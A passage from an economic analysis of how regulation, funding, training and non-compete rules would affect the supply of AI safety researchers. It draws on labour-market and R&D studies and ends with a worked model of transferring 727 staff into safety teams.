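| 0.5 | 19% | 9% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 1.6 |

The figures in the last column are high because everyone already in the job gets the raise too. Employing 100 researchers at $1 million each costs $100 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, spending another $30 million adds nine people, at about $3.3 million each. Almost two-thirds of the extra money goes to raises for the original 100.

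In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data to compare scientists' pay with changes in federal research spending. He found that spending raised pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations. Romer reports that during the military build-up under President Reagan, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, which by Goolsbee's estimates raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising in every field.

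Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher pay as if it were more research. He also found that when the government bids up the pay of electrical engineers, firms without federal contracts, such as a computer manufacturer, have to pay their own engineers more. Similarly, if a law made the frontier developers employ many more safety researchers, university groups and charities might have to match the new salaries or lose people, and some of the developers' new researchers would come from the rest of the field.

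### How well this fits AI

Goolsbee's evidence covers how spending, without compulsion, affects whole professions in the short run. AI skills seem similarly scarce. Castaneda and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that only about 1 per cent of the workforce has specialised AI skills, while the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from about 7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025. A sudden rise in spending on all AI research would presumably go largely into pay.

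Safety research is a small part of that market, though, so it can grow even if the total number of AI researchers is fixed. Romer considers a similar argument that research grants, even if they create no new scientists, can move existing ones to the firms that receive the grants. He replies that this helps the country only if officials allocate scientists better than the market does, which even the grants' strongest supporters hesitate to claim. Supporters of a safety reservation do claim this about safety work, because they think the market ignores its benefit to outsiders. Romer's argument is therefore stronger against a general subsidy for AI research than against one aimed at safety.

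Nobody appears to have estimated the elasticity for safety work in particular, which is the one that matters here. It should be higher than the figure for AI research as a whole, since a capability researcher can switch to safety without another degree. Romer cites a study by Scott Stern which found that scientists with doctorates would accept substantially lower pay for jobs that let them keep doing science. Researchers who care about AI risk may likewise accept lower pay to work on safety, but once they have moved, the next ones will want more money.

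Salaries also make up a smaller share of costs in frontier AI research than in the research Goolsbee studied. He points out that most research spending then went to pay, and Romer reports that equipment took only 5 to 7 per cent of university research budgets. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Extra money for an AI safety team could go mainly to chips and have little effect on pay, so a donor who wants to fund more people has to specify that in the grant.

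A single large employer can affect researchers' pay. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, finds that an American firm can attract only a limited number of additional inventors by paying more, and that larger employers have more power over pay. Such an employer can hold pay down by hiring fewer people, which in Lehr's model lowers American economic growth by 0.12 percentage points a year. A developer might likewise turn away a safety researcher who is worth her own salary, because hiring her would mean raising her colleagues' pay as well. A staff floor would remove that choice, but the developer could meet the floor by transferring its own people, which would add nobody to the field.

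### Training more people

Romer preferred to respond to a fixed supply of scientists and engineers by enlarging it. He thought the United States had spent 20 years subsidising companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train more of them. Between 1981 and 1995, while personal computers and the internet were spreading, the annual number of engineering graduates rose and then fell back to its 1981 level.

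Romer blamed the universities more than the students. About 12 per cent of white students entered college planning to study natural sciences, but 8 per cent of graduates earned a degree in them, and in engineering the share fell from 9 to 5 per cent. In a sample of selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Universities had to keep staff in every department busy and had little reason to make science degrees easier to finish. Students also knew little about how much they would earn with a science degree. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering about graduates' pay, and none supplied the distribution of salaries.

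Romer suggested paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate, at a cost of $1 billion a year, and setting national examinations so that universities could not relabel other degrees as science. He also proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any programme. The government would offer them to a random selection of promising school-leavers and compare their careers with those of the others. AI safety funders could copy this random selection cheaply. If a fellowship has twice as many qualified applicants as places, choosing among them by lottery and comparing the two groups' later careers would show how many people enter the field because of it.

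Training is slow, however. Romer counts four years for a first degree and another four to eight for a doctorate, so a student who starts in 2027 would finish between 2035 and 2039. By then, AI systems may have taken over most research. Short courses that retrain working engineers and physicists suit safety research better, although other employers want these people too.

Foreign students responded to new places much faster than Americans did. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities gave to foreigners rose from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number for citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Visas may therefore be a faster way than scholarships for a government to get more safety researchers within a few years. Either way, the graduates will need jobs. Among American life scientists, the share without a permanent full-time job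 in science five or six years after their doctorates rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 39 per cent in 1995.

### What happened when Michigan enforced non-competes

An employer can make it harder for people to leave instead of trying to attract them. The best evidence on how well this works comes from an apparent mistake by the Michigan legislature. The state had banned non-compete clauses since 1905, but in March 1985 it repealed a group of old antitrust laws that included the ban. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention non-competes. Lawyers soon noticed that companies could now enforce them.

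Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that still did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They then compared how mobility changed in Michigan and in the other states, which helps separate the effect of the change from that of a national boom or recession.

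Mobility rose among inventors elsewhere, and Michigan's inventors fell behind, though they did not move less often than before. The 2008 draft puts the relative fall at 19.8 per cent for inventors outside the car industry. A later chapter, Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements*, gives an overall figure of 8.1 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

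The method misses inventors who rarely patent, and it doesn't show exactly when someone moved or whether they resigned or were dismissed. These faults affect every state, so they should distort the comparison between states less than they distort the number of moves. The car industry's troubles do not explain the result, because inventors at Michigan car firms became more mobile over the period.

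The law had a larger effect on specialists. Someone who writes general-purpose software can join a firm in another industry without breaking her noncompete agreement, but every firm that wants to hire a speech-recognition scientist may be a competitor of her current employer. Alignment researchers are in much the same position as the speech-recognition scientist.

Marx also interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter left the industry, and they described lower pay, fading skills and lost contacts. They left because they expected trouble, although no former employer had sued any of them. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), a separate study of the Michigan change, found that technical staff there became more likely to switch industry and that those who did earned less, which suggests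 their old skills were worth less in the new job.

Marx and Fleming report that some inventors moved from states that enforced non-competes to states that did not, and that the most productive and best-connected were the most likely to leave Michigan. A country that tied AI researchers to their employers could lose its best ones in the same way.

A non-compete is a mild form of compulsion, because courts enforce it but it doesn't force anyone to work. It also seems a weak way to keep a safety team together. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers would otherwise leave for rivals in a year. If non-competes cut those departures by 8.1 per cent, the company would keep fewer than two of the 20. If they cut them by 19.8 per cent, it would keep about four. Some of those who still left would go into other fields, so safety research would lose them. In California, the non-compete would be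 void.

### American research in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development to develop weapons and medicines, and its record can be used to test what a sudden redirection of research can produce. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all its 2,254 contracts with 461 companies, universities and other contractors. The contracts were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

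Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from the Office's research, then tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

Before 1940, the clusters that later received more of the Office's work were growing no faster than the others. Their patenting jumped during the war, fell back when the contracts ended, and rose sharply in the 1950s. Doubling the Office's share of a cluster's patents was associated with 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. Middlesex, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar, was an extreme case. Communications patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 were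 more than ten times their pre-war number.

Gross and Sampat think it unlikely that the Office chose places that were about to grow anyway, because officials picked projects to win the war, with little concern for commercial prospects, and because the clusters had grown in parallel until then. The results also compare clusters with each other, so if a physicist moved from Ohio to Massachusetts and patented there instead, the gap would widen without any gain for the country. But after the war, American patenting in the technologies the Office supported also grew faster than foreign patenting, which suggests a national gain as well.

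The Office relied more on money than on compulsion. It mostly signed contracts with the universities and firms where scientists already worked, or gathered them in new laboratories at universities, whereas in the First World War the government had drawn them out of their laboratories. The war still limited scientists' other choices, and many would have felt obliged to help without being paid more. The Office's experience is therefore a poor guide to how much a government would have to pay AI researchers in peacetime. According to Gross and Sampat, the Office was shorter of research talent than of funding.

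Two lessons probably carry over to AI. A government can redirect research quickly by contracting with existing groups, and concentrating people in a few places may help the work continue after the contracts end. The size of the effect carries over much less well, because safety research produces few patents and a gain that took until 1960 to reach 20 per cent is slow for a field whose leading companies expect to automate their research within years. Gross and Sampat also found that wartime spending changed the direction of later private research. If safety research had similar lasting effects, some could be on AI capabilities, since the people and methods would remain after the money stopped.

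### Defence research and private spending

Public money might also displace research that companies would have paid for themselves. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests this with data on industries across OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may support industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used changes in defence research spending that they could predict without looking at an industry's own prospects. For example, a government that feels threatened may spend more on aerospace research whether or not its aerospace companies are doing well.

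They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in research that companies paid for themselves. These are percentages of different totals, so if the government funds $100 million of an industry's research and companies fund $500 million, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in $25 million to $30 million from the companies.

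This seems to contradict Goolsbee, who found that government spending crowds out private research. Both findings can be right, because the firms that lose out in Goolsbee's account are those without federal support that have to pay their engineers more, while Moretti and colleagues mainly track spending in the industries and firms that receive support. Private spending can also rise, by Romer's identity, because pay has risen, even if no more people are employed. Higher pay can't explain the whole increase, however, because the additional private research also raised productivity.

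The study concerns money, and it suggests that public funding of safety research need not make developers cut their own, though it doesn't establish that they would spend more. A defence contractor that develops a better engine for the air force can sell a version to airlines, so it has good reason to invest alongside the government. A developer whose safety research mainly protects outsiders has less reason to invest because it has less to sell. Where safety research does help the product, public money could lead developers to spend more on capability instead. Moretti and colleagues found that a government's spending also raised private research in the same industry abroad, so some of any extra spending on safety or capability might occur in other countries.

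### Small grants to former Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists kept their skills but lost much of their funding and pay. In 1993 a foundation financed by George Soros offered them emergency grants of about $500. More than 28,000 scientists received grants. Applicants generally needed at least three recent articles in leading journals.

In a 2017 study, the economist Ina Ganguli used that threshold to estimate the grants' effects. Scientists with three qualifying articles were probably much like those with two, but only those with three got the money. For scientists near the threshold, a grant more than doubled later publications and made them more likely to stay in science. These effects lasted well beyond the year of the award.

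Inflation had reduced many scientists' salaries to a few tens of dollars a month, so $500 could decide whether someone stayed in a laboratory or went into trade. An equivalent grant would make no difference to a researcher choosing between a safety team and a product team at OpenAI, but it might matter to a postdoctoral researcher who does good alignment work and is about to take a software job because her funding has ended. Keeping someone who can already do the research is also quicker than training a replacement. The study does not show what happens when funders pay people who had no wish to do the work, because every recipient was already a scientist who had applied.

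### Moving 727 people into safety work

None of these studies gives a figure that a regulator could apply directly to AI developers, but an example can show which assumptions matter. Glass.ai, as reported in Mint, counted 373 safety staff among about 11,000 employees at four developers. Suppose a rule raised the safety staff to 1,100, or 10 per cent, through transfers within the companies. The companies would have to move 727 people, or 6.8 per cent of the 10,627 who did other work.

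Suppose also that output depends on staff numbers through the same kind of formula used earlier for AI progress and labour, so that multiplying the staff by *m* multiplies output by *m*^*a*. Doubling a team then gives 1.41 times the output if *a* is 0.5, and 1.68 times if *a* is 0.75. Returns diminish partly because the best projects already have staff. Both exponents are illustrative, and nobody has measured the right one for safety research. Headcount may be a poor guide to output whatever the exponent. According to the Mint column, a core team of about a dozen people in a company of about 4,000 did most of Google DeepMind's prize-winning work on proteins.

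With the square root, safety output rises to √(1,100 / 373) = 1.72 times its old level, while other output falls to √(9,900 / 10,627) = 0.965 of its old level, a drop of 3.5 per cent. With an exponent of 0.75, safety output rises to 2.25 times its old level and other output falls by 5.2 per cent.

| What happens | Safety output, *a* = 0.5 | Other output, *a* = 0.5 | Safety output, *a* = 0.75 | Other output, *a* = 0.75 |
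|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 727 change their work fully | 1.72 times | −3.5% | 2.25 times | −5.2% |
| A quarter of the moves are relabelling | 1.57 times | −2.6% | 1.97 times | −3.9% |
| The companies refill every vacated job | 1.72 times | No change | 2.25 times | No change |
| The people moved are half as productive in safety | 1.41 times | −3.5% | 1.67 times | −5.2% |
| Each safety worker does a fifth of a job's worth of capability work | 1.72 times | −2.8% | 2.25 times | −4.1% |
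| The same spillover, with every job refilled | 1.72 times | +0.7% | 2.25 times | +1.0% |
| A quarter relabelled, the rest half as productive, vacated jobs refilled | 1.32 times | No change | 1.51 times | No change |

If a quarter of the 727 moves exist only on paper because existing work was relabelled, 545 people really change their work and safety has 918 staff. Because of diminishing returns, losing a quarter of the added staff reduces the extra output by less than a quarter. The Chinese tax study found that companies had relabelled about a quarter of their reported research. Romer reports that American tax authorities rejected 20 to 30 per cent of the research spending that firms claimed, though an honest firm can also misjudge what qualifies.

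Poor matching of people to jobs has a larger effect. If the people who move are half as productive as existing safety staff, the rise in safety output shrinks from 72 to 41 per cent, while their old teams lose as much as before. Half may be too low for an engineer who already builds testing software and too high for a database specialist in her first months on interpretability. The 41 per cent figure also leaves out supervision. There would be almost two newcomers for each experienced person, and if each newcomer took up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time, the rise would shrink to 33 per cent. A company could train people more easily if it moved them over two years.

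If the four companies hire replacements, the safety gain stays the same, but capability work does not slow and the rule costs more. They would employ 727 more people, an increase of 6.6 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to raise everyone's pay by 14 per cent to attract them, and the pay bill would grow by 21 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, pay would rise by 3 per cent and the bill by 10 per cent. The higher elasticity is more plausible because the four companies can hire from the rest of the industry.

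In the table, capability spillover speeds up other work only when the companies refill the jobs, and then by 1 per cent at most. Someone who mainly wants to slow capability research therefore could not rely on a safety floor alone and would have to limit total staff or compute.

The total of 11,000 includes non-technical staff, few of whom could do safety research. If only 5,500 employees were technical and all 727 came from them, the rule would take 14.2 per cent of the technical staff not already in safety. Technical output outside safety would fall by 7.4 per cent with the square root and by 10.8 per cent with an exponent of 0.75. The proportional gain in safety output would stay the same.

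The calculation also assumes that the enlarged teams get enough compute and direction. If their compute stayed the same, each safety researcher would have about a third as much as before. AI agents could change the numbers in either direction, by doing the work of the people who moved or by making each good supervisor more productive.

The 3.5 per cent loss falls on a group 28 times as large as the one that gains 72 per cent. If the average safety worker produced as much value as the average colleague, the transfer would destroy more value than it created, because the newcomers add less than the staff already there. Under the square-root assumption, the companies and the public together gain only if the average safety worker now produces at least 1.4 times as much value as the average colleague, counting the harm prevented to people outside the company. If a quarter of the moves are relabelling,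 the other newcomers are half as productive and the vacated jobs stay empty, the threshold rises to about 2.3 times.
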